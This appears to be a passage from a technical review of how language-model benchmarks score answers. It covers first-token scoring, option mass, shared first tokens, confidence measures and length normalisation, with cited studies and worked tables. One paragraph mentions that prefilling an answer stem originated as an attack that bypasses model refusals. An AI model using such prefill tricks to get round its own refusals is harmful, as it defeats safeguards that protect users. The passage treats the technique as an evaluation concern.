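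Low option mass is a warning, but the options may still be in a useful order. Guo and colleagues found this in lm-polygraph, a software library for measuring model uncertainty. One of its methods asks a model whether its own answer is "(A) True" or "(B) False", then reads the probability of the word "True". On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the Qwen3 models usually started with "(A" or "(B", matching the labels. The probability of "True" alone had an average AUC of 0.473 for predicting whether the answer was right. Renormalising "True" against "False" at the same position raised this to 0.860, although the two words together had almost no probability. Ending the stem with an open bracket and comparing "A" with "B" gave 0.868. Renormalising worked here but failed in the forecasting task, and the two cases could only be told apart by comparing the scores with the true outcomes.

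Some scoring methods can hide a missing answer. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) takes the 20 most probable first tokens, keeps the option letters among them and renormalises their probabilities. If no usable letter appears, it assigns every option the same probability. In the results, a model that was not about to answer therefore looks the same as one that is evenly divided between the options. Evaluators who use such a rule should report how often it applies.

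The failure can also affect model graders. In 27 of the 131 grading configurations that Guo and colleagues examined in OpenCompass, an evaluation package, a judge model sees a question with lettered options and must reply A if the answer being graded is correct or B if it is incorrect. If the judge answers the quoted question instead, the program accepts its letter as a verdict. They tested one configuration on 500 cases with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the judge. When the right option's letter matched the wrong verdict, the judge gave that verdict 44 times. When they reordered the options so that the right one was C or D, the judge gave the wrong verdict once.

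### What an answer stem can and cannot repair

Cappelletti and colleagues distinguish two failures that a stem can fix. A reply may begin with a token that is not an option, as in "I believe the answer is A", or with a valid letter that isn't the answer, as in "A possible answer could be C". Option mass detects only the first failure, because the article "A" can be the same token as the label "A".

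Across eight models and 14 tests, their stem ("Given the question and the possible options, my answer is: ") raised average option-only accuracy by 1.8 to 25.9 points, depending on the model. Adding "Please answer only with" and the list of options to the prompt was less reliable. It lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on an easy science test from 90.2% to 78.7%, while the stem raised it to 94.7%. Guo and colleagues likewise found that marking off the quoted question and asking Qwen3-4B not to answer it left 43 of 64 items with an option mass below 0.5, whereas the stem left two.

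Stems don't work equally well for every model. When the model could choose any token in its vocabulary, Phi-4 started with a valid letter on 10.7% of MMLU questions without the stem and on only 41.2% with it. For Mistral-Nemo on a test of social reasoning, the share fell slightly with the stem, from 56.5% to 53.9%. Adding a stem also changes how the prompt ends, so the evaluator has to repeat the tokenization procedure.

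When a model reasons before answering, its first token may not be part of the answer. In one test, lm-polygraph left the reasoning mode of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on, and for all 64 items the most probable first token was the marker that opens the reasoning. A first-token score at that position does not measure the answer. The evaluator can switch the reasoning off or score the answer after it, but these two methods measure different things.

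A stem also changes the behaviour under test. Prefilling began as an attack that gets models to comply with requests they would otherwise refuse. *My Answer is C* reports that Llama2-7b-Chat refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios subject when it could respond freely. Bypassing such refusals with a stem may help an evaluator find out which option a model favours, but it makes the test unsuitable for measuring what users will see.

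### High option mass with a shared first token

Even when nearly all the probability falls on the options' first tokens, the score cannot distinguish the options if those tokens are the same. Guo and colleagues found an example in G-Eval, a method in which a model rates summaries from 1 to 5. One of its prompts ends with "Coherence:" and no space. On Qwen3-4B, the digits 1 to 5 had an option mass of about 0.00001 because the model was about to write a space first. Adding a space before each option raised the mass to 0.994. But the tokenizer encodes that space separately from the digit, so all five ratings began with the same space token.

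On all seven models tested, every summary got the same first-token score for every rating, so a correlation with human ratings couldn't be calculated. Full names that share a first name have the same problem (see the next section). For G-Eval, the evaluator can either put the space in the prompt and read the digit, or score each option's whole token sequence. Scoring whole sequences agreed with the human ratings better than G-Eval's original digits did in 19 of 28 comparisons, and less well in the other nine.

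Whether options share a first token depends on the model's vocabulary. The ratings " 1" to " 5" share one on all seven of those models, but not on GPT-2, which has a separate token for each digit with its leading space. On all 11 models that Guo and colleagues checked, " yes" and " no" had different first tokens, while " (A)" and " (B)" shared one. An evaluator therefore has to check with each model's tokenizer.

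### Six checks before trusting the score

Guo and colleagues recommend six checks for any evaluation that compares a fixed set of answers at one position:

1. Measure the option mass. If the median is below 0.5, most of the probability lies outside the options' first tokens on at least half of the items.
2. Look at the most probable token in the whole vocabulary. An answer letter where the prompt asked for a number suggests that the model is answering something else.
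3. Let the model continue from the scored position and read the text. This shows whether an "A" is an answer, a label or the start of a sentence.
4. Encode each option after the rendered prompt and confirm that the first tokens differ.
5. Inspect the last characters of the rendered prompt, and test whether adding a missing space changes the result.
6. Try an answer stem, repeat the other checks with it in place, and compare the new score with the outcome that it should predict.

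In their data, the option mass and the most probable token led to different conclusions on only 13 of 1,024 readings. Both are worth recording because they come from the same forward pass as the score. The sixth check, comparing scores with real outcomes, takes more work because it needs known answers, but it is the only one of the six that tests whether the score measures what the evaluator intended.

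## What a first-token match credits and what it misses

First-token scoring can score an answer incorrectly even when the target token is right. It falsely credits a wrong answer that starts with the target token, such as "Anne Frank" when the reference is "Anne Sullivan". It also falsely rejects a right answer that starts with a different token, for instance because the model uses an alias or begins with an article or a title. A model that writes "the Netherlands" fails if the target token is " Netherlands".

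Ruscio and Thompson (2026) report enough detail in *On the Tip of the Tongue* to count both errors. They gave eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters 500 questions from PopQA, a set of short factual questions with a list of aliases for each answer. The models generated their answers freely, and an answer counted as right if it contained any of the aliases. The target token was the first token of the first alias listed. The counts below follow from their percentages.

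| Model | First-token matches | Right answers | False credits | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 142 | 140 | 18 | 16 |
| Mistral-7B | 130 | 134 | 15 | 19 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 117 | 113 | 16 | 12 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 101 | 96 | 20 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97 | 96 | 15 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 91 | 89 | 15 | 13 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 77 | 71 | 15 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 75 | 69 | 18 | 12 |

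The first-token and full-answer totals are close because the wrong answers that get credit nearly offset the right answers that don't. Llama-3.1-8B scores 28.4% by first token and 28.0% by full answer, although first-token matching marks 34 of its 500 answers incorrectly. Across the eight models, 12% to 24% of first-token matches are wrong answers, and 11% to 17% of right answers have no match. These errors matter little here to an evaluator who needs only the average, but a researcher who uses the matches to select facts a model knows, and then studies how it recalls them, would be studying a set in which up to 24% of the answers are wrong.

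For Llama-3.1-8B, accepting the first token of any alias reduces false rejections from 16 to 1 but increases false credits from 18 to 27, because each extra token gives wrong answers another way to match. The first-token score rises to 33.2%, five points above the true accuracy. A longer alias list can therefore make a first-token score less accurate, even though it makes a full-answer score fairer.

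### How many answers share a first token

False credit is possible only if a wrong answer can start with the same token as the right one. The collapse rate measures how common this is within one type of question. If O is the set of distinct answers and t₁(o) is the first token of answer *o*, then

collapse rate = (number of answers *o* in O for which some other answer in O has the same t₁) ÷ (number of answers in O).

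For a set made up of Anne Sullivan, Anne Frank and Mary Jones, the collapse rate is two thirds.

Rohweder and colleagues calculated this rate for the 47 relations of the LRE dataset, which pairs subjects such as people and countries with objects such as their mothers and capitals. The rate exceeds 25% for six relations and is highest for mothers (61%), fathers (58%) and universities (45%). Of the 69 universities in the data, 29 have names that begin with "University". When the researchers asked OLMo-3-7B, an open model, where 91 people had studied, its first token was "University" for 54 of them. First-token scoring marks this as correct for anyone whose university's name begins with that word, even if the model would have gone on to name a different university.

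The collapse rate ignores how often each answer occurs, so it can't predict the number of false credits. Answers naming mothers have a higher rate than answers naming universities, but mothers' first names are varied, so a model that always guessed "Mary" would seldom match, while one that always guessed "University" often would. The score of a model that gives the most common first token to every question is therefore worth calculating too. An evaluator can calculate both figures from the answer list and the tokenizer alone, before running any model.

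### What "linearly decodable" means when only the first token counts

The LRE dataset comes from *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, in which Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) tested whether a simple formula could replace part of the computation that takes a model from a subject to a fact about it. A model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a vector (a list of numbers) for every token. Let **s** be the middle-layer vector for the last token of the subject, such as "Miles Davis", and let **o** be the final-layer vector from which the model predicts the next token, such as "trumpet". The researchers approximated the computation from **s** to **o** by **o** ≈ β*W***s** + **b**, where *W* is the derivative of **o** with respect to **s**, averaged over eight examples of the relation, **b** is a constant vector for the relation, and β is a scaling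 factor. They then applied the formula to new subjects and measured its faithfulness, which is the share of subjects for which its most probable token matches the model's own. In GPT-J, an open model, faithfulness was above 60% for almost half of the 47 relations, and Hernandez and colleagues concluded that these relations are linearly decodable from the subject's vector.

They state that only the object's first token counts towards success. This matters little for a relation like musical instruments, where most answers are short and start differently. For universities, the linear formula and the model can agree because both produce "University". That agreement shows that the formula can predict how the name begins, but not that it can tell the University of Chicago from the University of Michigan. Rohweder and colleagues add that the final-layer vector is geared to predicting the next token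 and may hold no information about later ones.

There is some evidence that this has inflated the result for universities. Rohweder and colleagues built a score that predicts a relation's faithfulness without using the relation itself. Across 28 relations, the score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the measured values. The universities relation was 26 percentage points more faithful than the trend predicted, which they attribute to the small number of possible answers the formula has to choose from. The relation between first names and gender exceeded the trend by a similar 29 points, but its answers are single words, so a match at least identifies the whole answer.

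Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, measured how much of the faithfulness across relations a default token could explain. Their baseline ignores the subject and always gives the model's most frequent first token for the relation. Averaged over 28 relations, it agreed with the model about 20% of the time in each of four models, while the fitted linear maps agreed 53% to 56% of the time. The maps do much better, but a constant answer still gets more than a third of their score. Some of the baseline's success is also legitimate, since a relation may have one very common answer.

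Lu and colleagues also used a measure that covers the whole answer. They averaged the model's vectors over all the answer's tokens and tested how much closer a linear map brought the subject's vector to that average. Across the 28 relations, this measure correlated with first-token faithfulness at 0.86 to 0.90, so the ranking of relations by linearity seems to hold up well. The faithfulness score for an individual relation is less reliable, especially if many of its answers share a first token. Shared first tokens did not inflate the scores for mothers and fathers, the two relations with the highest collapse rates. The formula for fathers agreed with OLMo-3-7B only 7.5% of the time, compared with 87.5% for capitals. Shared first tokens are therefore unlikely to explain most of the relations that Hernandez and colleagues called linearly decodable.

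Later studies kept this criterion. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) defines faithfulness as accuracy on the predicted object token. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) scores its linear readouts of a model's vectors against the answer's first token and leaves the effect of tokenization to future work. Rohweder and colleagues recommend scoring complete answers when overlapping first tokens are unavoidable, but they did not test a way to do so.

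### Restoring the first token without restoring the answer

Ruscio and Thompson studied why models sometimes give a wrong answer when the right one is detectable in their middle layers. Part of their study measures how much of the right answer a model recovers when it recovers the right first token.

They started from the questions on which the target token failed to rank first among tokens containing a letter or digit. A token's logit is the product of the model's final vector **h** and a fixed output vector for that token. Let **u** be the output vector of the right token, scaled to length 1. The product **h**·**u** then measures how strongly the final vector supports that token. The researchers replaced **h** with

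**h** + (*T* − **h**·**u**)**u**,

which changes the support for the right token to *T* and leaves the rest of the vector alone. For *T* they used the median support among questions that the same model had answered correctly. They made this edit only for the first token of the answer, where they also blocked tokens without a letter or digit, and let the model generate the rest normally.

The edit uses the right token from the reference answer, so it can't correct a model when the right answer is unknown. It tests what would happen if the model had supported the right token as strongly as it usually does when it succeeds.

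With the edit, the eight models produced the right first token on 82.7% to 92.5% of the failures, but got the full answer right on only 30.5% to 38.0%. Changing the final vector by the same amount in a random direction put the right token first in at most 0.6% of cases. The block on tokens without letters or digits had little effect by itself. In five other models, from the Qwen3 family, the block alone gave right answers on 1.5% to 5.0% of the failures, while the edit gave right answers on 20.7% to 37.1%.

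The two success rates give a lower limit on how often a first-token match credits a wrong answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, 84.6% of the failures had the right first token after the edit and 38.0% had the right answer, so at least 46.6% had the right token and a wrong answer. That is at least 55% of the restored tokens. The same calculation gives at least 59% for each of the other seven models. The exact shares can't be calculated from these rates because some right answers begin with an alias, so a model can succeed without the target token. Some of the restored tokens were also the first token of another answer to the same type of question, so the model may have gone on to name that person or place instead.

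Without the edit, by contrast, only 12% to 24% of the first-token matches were wrong answers. A likely reason is that the first token a model chooses is evidence of what it will write next. A model that chooses "Anne" itself is often about to write "Anne Sullivan", but the token no longer provides that evidence when a researcher forces it on a question the model was getting wrong. A first-token score that works well for ordinary answers may therefore be much less reliable after an intervention that pushes the model towards the target token.

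Scoring only the first token can also favour the wrong intervention. Ruscio and Thompson tried a second version of the edit, which also adjusted the support for the strongest competing token. For Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the share of correct first tokens from 84.6% to 90.5% but slightly lowered the share of correct answers, from 38.0% to 36.9%.

### The case for the first token

The same kind of evidence can support a more favourable view. In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), a separate paper with the same main title, Sok, Yeom and colleagues gave models the first token of the reference answer and let them continue, a method they call First-Token Cueing. They tested 16 open models, with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, on three sets of English questions, and another model graded the answers. The main results cover only reference answers of at least two tokens, because the cue gives away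 a single-token answer.

The cue corrected 21.6% of the smallest model's errors and 48.6% of Llama-3.2 3B's, the highest share of any model. It corrected between 40% and 50% of errors for all but the three weakest models. The cue also made some right answers wrong, but every model gained at least 3.7 right answers for each one it lost. In Llama-3.1 8B, the first token alone was enough to correct more errors than all longer beginnings of the answer combined.

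These results are close to those of Ruscio and Thompson, even though the two studies used different questions, models and methods. In both, the right first token corrects a substantial share of errors, but less than half. Sok and colleagues conclude that in many errors the model fails to start an answer it could complete. Ruscio and Thompson stress that restoring the start of an answer often doesn't restore the rest. The two conclusions are compatible, but the second matters more for scoring, because an evaluator who credits the first token can't tell which answers the model would complete.

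Sok and colleagues also found that a model is most uncertain at the start of its answer. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens and low when one token has nearly all of it. On TriviaQA, the entropy of Llama-3.1 8B was highest at the first token of the answer and fell sharply afterwards. First-token entropy separated right answers from wrong ones nearly as well as the average entropy over the whole answer, and much better than the entropy of the second or third token. This fits the finding of *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that the first token of a long answer becomes the top prediction at a later layer than the rest. In Llama3-8B, this first happened at layer 25, compared with layer 20 for a single-token answer.

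A cue might succeed merely by giving information away. Someone told that the host of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" could guess Paris without knowing the fact. Several checks suggest that this is not the whole explanation:

- A random first token lowered accuracy in every model, by 22.7 points on average. In the two Llama models tested, so did a plausible wrong one, by 7 to 15 points.
- Most of the errors that the cue corrected (77% for Llama-3.1 8B and 62% for the 70B version) were on questions that the model also got right in at least one of 16 attempts with step-by-step reasoning and no cue.
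- Sok and colleagues compared the right first token with a wrong one of the same answer type and similar probability. Four models continued the right one with lower entropy on 60% to 67% of questions, where chance would give 50%.

The last result is a modest preference, and some of the cue's effect probably comes from the information it contains. The benefit also depends on how many answers share the token. For questions where none of the model's likely first tokens could begin the reference answer, Sok and colleagues compared the cue with the best result from completing each of those likely tokens. The cue did 8 points better if its token began only one answer in the dataset, 10 to 16 points better if 2 to 20 answers shared it, and less than 2 points better if 21 or more did. A token like "University" does little to help a model reach the right answer, so matching it is weak evidence that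 the model can produce the full answer.

Even when a token is the complete reference answer, the model's final answer can be wrong. When the cue was the whole answer, the grading model judged the final answers right only 86% to 93% of the time. Llama-3.1 8B, for example, extended "Colorado" to "Colorado River" and "Cow" to "Cowpox". The true failure rate is probably somewhat lower, because the grading model tended to reject some right answers. Still, the filter described earlier, which keeps only single-token answers, does not remove every false credit.

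### Predicting correctness and establishing it

If uncertainty at the first token predicts errors, a developer can use it as a cheap warning sign. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, define first-token confidence by taking the 100 most probable tokens at the first position that carries part of the answer, after any spaces, punctuation or opening words such as "Answer:". They rescale these probabilities to add up to 1 and call them p₁ to p₁₀₀. Then

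confidence = 1 − *H* / ln 100, where *H* = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

*H* is the entropy. The confidence is 1 if one token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely.

Gabriel and Wang tested first-token confidence on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 1,000 questions each from PopQA and TriviaQA. Its average AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.820. A common alternative, which samples ten more answers and uses another model to check how many agree in meaning with the original, reached 0.793. Asking the models to state their own confidence gave 0.700. The advantage over sampling was statistically significant in only three of the six combinations of model and dataset, so Gabriel and Wang describe the two methods as roughly equal. First-token confidence needs about one eleventh as much generation, which is a good practical reason to use it.

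This use of the first token differs from first-token scoring because the confidence formula contains no reference answer. It measures how concentrated the probability is on any token, so a wrong answer given with high confidence gets a high value. Gabriel and Wang warn that the method is not expected to catch such errors. With an AUC of 0.82, the wrong answer has the higher confidence in about 18 of every 100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

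Shared first tokens and aliases affect confidence too. A model that is almost certain to write "University" has a confidence near 1, even if many universities are equally likely to follow. A model that divides its probability equally between "Anne" and "Annie", both leading to Anne Sullivan, has a confidence of 1 − ln 2 / ln 100, or 0.85. A model divided equally between "Anne Sullivan" and "Mary Jones" also gets 0.85, although only this model is split between two different people.

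Gabriel and Wang needed graded full answers to show that first-token confidence predicts correctness. They had a judge model compare each answer with the reference and its aliases, then checked how well confidence predicted the verdicts. Anyone using first-token confidence on new questions also has to grade a sample of full answers, because the confidence level that separates mostly right from mostly wrong answers may differ between subjects. Average AUC already differs a good deal between PopQA (0.875) and TriviaQA (0.764). First-token confidence can help decide which answers to check, but scoring a benchmark still requires comparing the model's answers with the correct ones.

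### How script and tokenizer change what a match means

A first token may be a whole name or one letter, and a match on a whole name is much stronger evidence. Sok and colleagues counted how often the first token of the reference answer is a single character in MKQA, a dataset with the same questions in many languages.

| Language | Gemma 3 tokenizer | Llama 3 tokenizer | Qwen2.5 tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|
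| English | 38.3% | 19.5% | 46.8% |
| Spanish | 39.5% | 21.9% | 49.3% |
| Arabic | 58.5% | 38.1% | 54.3% |
| Japanese | 60.3% | 49.7% | 71.3% |
| Russian | 64.9% | 56.3% | 87.7% |
| Chinese | 84.1% | 64.1% | 77.5% |
| Korean | 91.0% | 65.2% | 93.5% |

How much one character reveals about the answer depends on the script. Without a cue, Qwen2.5 72B answered 38.9% of the Chinese questions and 39.5% of the Russian questions correctly. The cue raised its accuracy by 11.0 points in Chinese but only 3.7 in Russian. Sok and colleagues suggest this is because one Chinese character narrows down the answer far more than one Cyrillic letter. A first-token match is also likely to give more false credit in Russian than in Chinese, since many wrong answers start with the same letter as the correct one.

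Numbers can cause the same trouble in English. Some tokenizers encode each digit separately, so the target token for 1776 is "1", and every year from 1000 to 1999 matches it. If the tokenizer takes three digits at a time, the target is "177", which only the years 1770 to 1779 match.

The same questions can therefore be a stricter test for one model than for another. On the three English question sets, the first token was the complete answer for 15.0% of questions with Gemma 3's tokenizer and 9.0% with Qwen2.5's. For this reason, Lu and colleagues compare first-token results only within each model. Before comparing languages or models by first token, an evaluator should at least report the average length of the target tokens and the collapse rate for each tokenizer.

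### When the first token is enough

First-token scoring is a good substitute for full-answer scoring if each likely first token leads to only one answer and each answer has only one likely first token. Fixed choices such as "yes" and "no" usually meet both conditions if the option mass is high. Test sentences also usually meet them if the evaluator has picked names with different first tokens. Among factual questions, those about capitals suit first-token scoring better than those about parents or universities, because few capitals share a first word. The score can also be adequate for estimating a rough average or ranking types of question, as the comparison by Lu and colleagues suggests, even if some individual marks are wrong.

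A first-token match works poorly for full names, titles of works, dates and other answers with a common opening. It also needs more caution when the experiment itself raises the probability of the target token, for example through a cue, an edit to the network or a prompt that contains part of the answer.

An evaluator can test the substitution on a few hundred questions. After calculating the collapse rate and the score for always giving the most common first token, the evaluator lets the model answer in full, with the same prompt and greedy decoding, and grades the answers against the alias list. Each question then falls into one of four groups. For Llama-3.1-8B, the results of Ruscio and Thompson give:

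| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| First token matches | 124 | 18 |
| First token does not match | 16 | 342 |

The false-credit rate is the share of matches in which the answer is wrong, 18 out of 142, or 12.7%. The false-rejection rate is the share of right answers that have no match, 16 out of 140, or 11.4%. Evaluations should report both rates, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel in the total scores, which differ by only two questions here.

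The sample needs enough first-token matches to give a useful estimate of the false-credit rate. With 142 matches, the 95% interval runs from about 8% to 19%. If 100 matches include no false credit, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. When a model gets few questions right, drawing extra questions from those where the first token matched is more efficient. The evaluator can then estimate the false-credit rate from that group and the number of missed right answers from the rest, weighting each group by its share of the full test.

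A low error rate for one model, language or type of question doesn't carry over to another, so each needs its own sample. In an experiment that changes the model or the prompt, the evaluator should grade full answers before and after the change. If false rejections are common, a better prompt may help. Ruscio and Thompson added three worked examples because, without them, models that had not been trained to follow instructions often began with a word that was not part of the answer. With the examples, in each of the eight models, at least 96.3% of the right answers began with the first token of an accepted alias. False credits are harder to remove, since they come from the answers themselves. If they are frequent enough to affect the conclusion, the evaluator has to score more of the answer than its first token.

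## Scoring the whole answer by its probability

The full-answer log-probability includes every token of an answer, so it can distinguish "Anne Sullivan" from "Anne Frank" without the model generating any text. But the evaluator has to decide where the answer ends and how to compare answers that differ in length or have several wordings.

### Which positions the program reads

The lm-eval program joins the prompt and the answer, drops the answer's last token and runs the model once. If the prompt has *n* tokens and the answer has *m*, the input has *n* + *m* − 1 tokens. As Biderman and colleagues specify, the program takes the log-probability of the next answer token at each of the last *m* positions and adds these values up.

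It is easy to be off by one position. If "Helen Keller's teacher was" has five tokens and "Anne Sullivan" has two, the input has six tokens because it leaves out the last answer token. The program reads the probabilities of "Anne" and "Sullivan" from the last two positions, the fifth and sixth.

| Position | Input token | Token to look up | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | was | Anne | 0.40 |
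| 6 | Anne | Sullivan | 0.30 |

The prediction of "Anne" is at the position of the token before it, "was". A program that looked up "Anne" at its own position, 6, would get the probability of a second "Anne" after the first. Because the result would look like an ordinary score, a one-token answer is a useful check on the program. Its score should equal the next-token log-probability after the prompt.

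When several answers follow the same prompt, the program can process the prompt once and reuse the result. Ding (2026) did this in *JET*, a program that chooses among supplied answers on consumer hardware. Combined with a faster way of resetting memory, it cut the running time on 541 requests by more than half, with identical outputs. The program has to restore the stored state before scoring each answer. An early version of JET that failed to keep the answers separate changed 9 of 20 test decisions. Small numerical differences can also change which answer the model chooses. When Ding ran one model through two graphics-card interfaces, its top choice differed on 328 of 14,042 MMLU questions, although its accuracy barely changed (82.62% and 82.57%).

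### Where the answer ends

The sum also includes outputs that continue past the answer, as the earlier example of "Charles Darwin's grandfather" showed. Anne Sullivan later became Anne Sullivan Macy, so a real model's score for "Anne Sullivan" would include outputs that continue with "Macy". This is harmless because both names belong to the same person.

However, "Guinea" and "Guinea-Bissau" are different countries. If the tokens of "Guinea" are also the first tokens of "Guinea-Bissau", the longer name can never have the higher probability, because each further token multiplies it by at most 1. A model can't get a question right if the answer is "Guinea-Bissau" and "Guinea" is among the options, however well it has learned the fact.

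Scoring an end marker solves this problem:

log P(answer, end | prompt) = log P(answer | prompt) + log P(end | prompt, answer).

Suppose a model gives "Guinea" a probability of 0.30, then continues with "-Bissau" at 0.80 or a line break at 0.15. After "Guinea-Bissau", it gives a line break a probability of 0.90. Without the line break, "Guinea" scores 0.30 and "Guinea-Bissau" scores 0.24, but including it lowers the scores to 0.045 and 0.216. To score the line break, the program must keep the answer's last token in the input, because the model predicts the line break from that position.

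The right end marker depends on the prompt. A chat model usually ends its reply with a special token, while a model that has seen worked examples on separate lines will probably write a line break. If the model sometimes writes a full stop first, the evaluator should add the probabilities of all the tokens that can end the answer at that point. Including an end marker also lowers the score of a model that would write "Anne Sullivan, who was herself partly blind", so it works best when the prompt reliably produces only a name. The standard calculation in lm-eval scores only the answer's tokens, and Ding also leaves out the end-of-turn token, so evaluators who want to score the ending have to add it themselves.

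### How length changes the ranking

Longer answers tend to have lower sums, so many evaluators divide the sum by the answer's length in tokens or characters. The choice of scoring method can change which answer scores highest. In the invented example below, the question is which country is the largest in Oceania, and the right answer is Australia.

| | Australia | Papua New Guinea | Tuvalu |
|---|---|---|---|
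| Tokens | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Characters | 9 | 16 | 6 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Sum of log-probabilities | −2.30 | −3.00 | −3.00 |
| Mean per token | −2.30 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Mean per character | −0.26 | −0.19 | −0.50 |

The sum puts Australia first. The mean per token puts both wrong answers ahead of it, and the mean per character puts only Papua New Guinea ahead.

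Ranking answers by their mean log-probability per token can favor a much less probable answer. A three-token foil beats a one-token answer with probability 0.10 whenever the foil's probability is above 0.10³, or 0.001. Such a foil can win because later tokens are often easy to predict. If "Papua" has a probability of 0.05 and "New" and "Guinea" are then almost certain, those two tokens raise the mean log-probability from −3.00 to −1.00, although they are no evidence that the model prefers the country.

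Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, found both kinds of error when models sorted texts into categories. On a set of questions from Yahoo, Llama 3.1 8B chose short labels such as "Health" and "Sports" too often under the sum. Under the per-token mean, it chose "Business & Finance" too often, because "Finance" is easy to predict after "Business &". Switching from the sum to the mean made little difference to Llama's average F1 score across eight datasets (54.2 to 54.7), but it raised F1 from 55.9 to 64.1 on a dataset with 150 categories and lowered it from 42.3 to 38.6 on one with five.

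### What speaks for each rule

The summed log-probability, unlike the average per token, gives the probability of the answer's tokens. With sampling at temperature 1, this is how often the model would begin its output with them, which makes the sum the natural choice for names and other short answers. Dividing by length is easier to justify when the options are long descriptions. A long idea can be worded in many equally good ways, and the test's author chose only one, so a low sum may reflect the wording more than the probability the model gives the idea.

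EleutherAI's early note *multiple choice normalization* explains why the group's software, lm-evaluation-harness, does not report the per-token mean. Two models could give every string the same probability and still get different means, because their tokenizers split the strings differently. Dividing by the number of characters or bytes avoids this problem.

A different correction subtracts the answer's log-probability after a neutral text, such as "Answer:" alone:

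score = log P(answer | prompt) − log P(answer | neutral text).

This is the pointwise mutual information between the prompt and the answer. It measures how much the prompt raises the answer's probability, so it removes the advantage of answers that are common everywhere. But the answer with the highest score may not be the most probable one. If a question raises "Australia" from 0.05 to 0.10 and "Tuvalu" from 0.001 to 0.05, Tuvalu scores higher because its probability rose fiftyfold. This method also requires scoring each answer a second time, after the neutral text. EleutherAI notes that GPT-3's developers used it on three tests and gave no reason beyond better results.

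According to lm-evaluation-harness' *Metrics* page, the software offers all of these rules except the per-token mean:

| Name in the software | Score that decides the model's choice |
|---|---|
| acc | Sum of log-probabilities |
| acc_norm | Sum divided by the number of characters |
| acc_bytes | Sum divided by the number of bytes |
| acc_mutual_info | Sum minus the answer's sum without the prompt |

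The name acc_norm has been used for both division by bytes and division by characters. Biderman and colleagues define it as division by bytes, as do EleutherAI's note and *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a set of tests in Italian. The two lengths are the same for unaccented English text, but in the usual encoding an accented letter takes two bytes and a Chinese character usually takes three. An evaluator should therefore report the formula and the software version as well as the name.

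### Whether the corrections work

The evidence doesn't support one correction for every test. *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* (Oostermeijer, 2026) found that dividing by length often over-corrects and creates a bias towards longer answers. The paper's alternative, Bayesian accuracy, calculates each answer's probability under an explicit assumption about how likely answers of each length are. It had less length bias than the sum or the normalised score across the benchmarks tested, and needs no extra forward passes. In *Evalita-LLM*, the sum and the normalised score gave similar accuracy when the options had comparable lengths. Where lengths varied slightly, the normalised score gave lower accuracy for most models, which the researchers had not expected.

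*Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested corrections on models that answer questions about images. Both mutual information and length normalisation raised accuracy when the correct option was shorter and lowered it when the correct option was longer, so the average gain was small or negative. This is surprising for length normalisation, which usually helps longer options. Evaluators can look for such effects by reporting accuracy separately for questions where the correct option is shorter than the wrong ones and questions where it is longer.

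Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense got better results in the classification tests by combining two corrections. They took the *m*-th root of each label's probability, which is equivalent to the per-token mean, and divided it by the same quantity after neutral inputs such as "N/A" and "Lorem ipsum". This raised average F1 by 6.9 to 8.8 points over the next best method, depending on the model, although it did worse than the plain sum on the two datasets with the fewest categories. Dividing by the neutral probabilities without taking the root reduced Llama 3.1 8B's average F1 to 15.4, because it penalised short labels so heavily that the model chose long ones regardless of the text. The version without the root is essentially the mutual-information score, so evaluators should be careful with that score when labels differ in length.

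Current studies use different rules. *Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)* (2026) reports accuracy under both the sum and the per-token mean, because the options on its science test differ in length. *LUMOS* (2026) reports the *m*-th root of the probability of an *m*-token reference answer, averaged over a dataset. This figure is harder to interpret than a probability, since a three-token answer with a probability of 0.05 gets 0.37 even though the model would write it only 5% of the time. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (2024) compared several scores and found that a model's choices depend on which one the evaluator uses. If the sum and the per-character mean lead to different conclusions, the evaluator should report both.

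Some test designs avoid comparing answers of different lengths. In *Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)*, Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024) score the same sentence after two contexts. In one item, a piano is in front of Ali, who then turns left or right. "The piano is right of Ali" should be more probable after the left turn, and "The piano is left of Ali" after the right turn. Each sentence has the same words and length in both contexts, so neither can explain a difference in its probability. The same method would compare the probability of "Anne Sullivan" after the prompt about Helen Keller's teacher with its probability after a prompt about someone else's teacher. This would show whether the model connects the name with the right person, but not whether it would give that name as its answer.

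### When splitting a word lowers its probability

Length corrections don't change how the tokenizer splits an answer, but the split can also affect how much probability the model gives to the text. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*. They asked how much less probability a model would give to the characters "hello" if its tokenizer had split them into "he" and "llo" instead of keeping them as one token. A perfect model would give the same probability in both cases, because the text is the same.

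Comparing ordinary one-token words with ordinary two-token words doesn't answer the question, because the tokenizer keeps frequent words whole and models predict frequent words better anyway. Feeding "he" and "llo" to a model that has "hello" in its vocabulary doesn't work either, because that split almost never appeared in its training data.

One solution is to compare strings on either side of the vocabulary cutoff. Byte-pair encoding adds merged tokens one at a time and stops at a size chosen in advance, such as 32,000. The last few strings added are very similar to the first few left out, but each added string is one token and each omitted string is two. If log-probability changes smoothly with merge order except for a sudden drop at the cutoff, the split is the likely cause of the drop. Social scientists call this a regression discontinuity design and use it, for example, to compare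 students just above and just below a pass mark.

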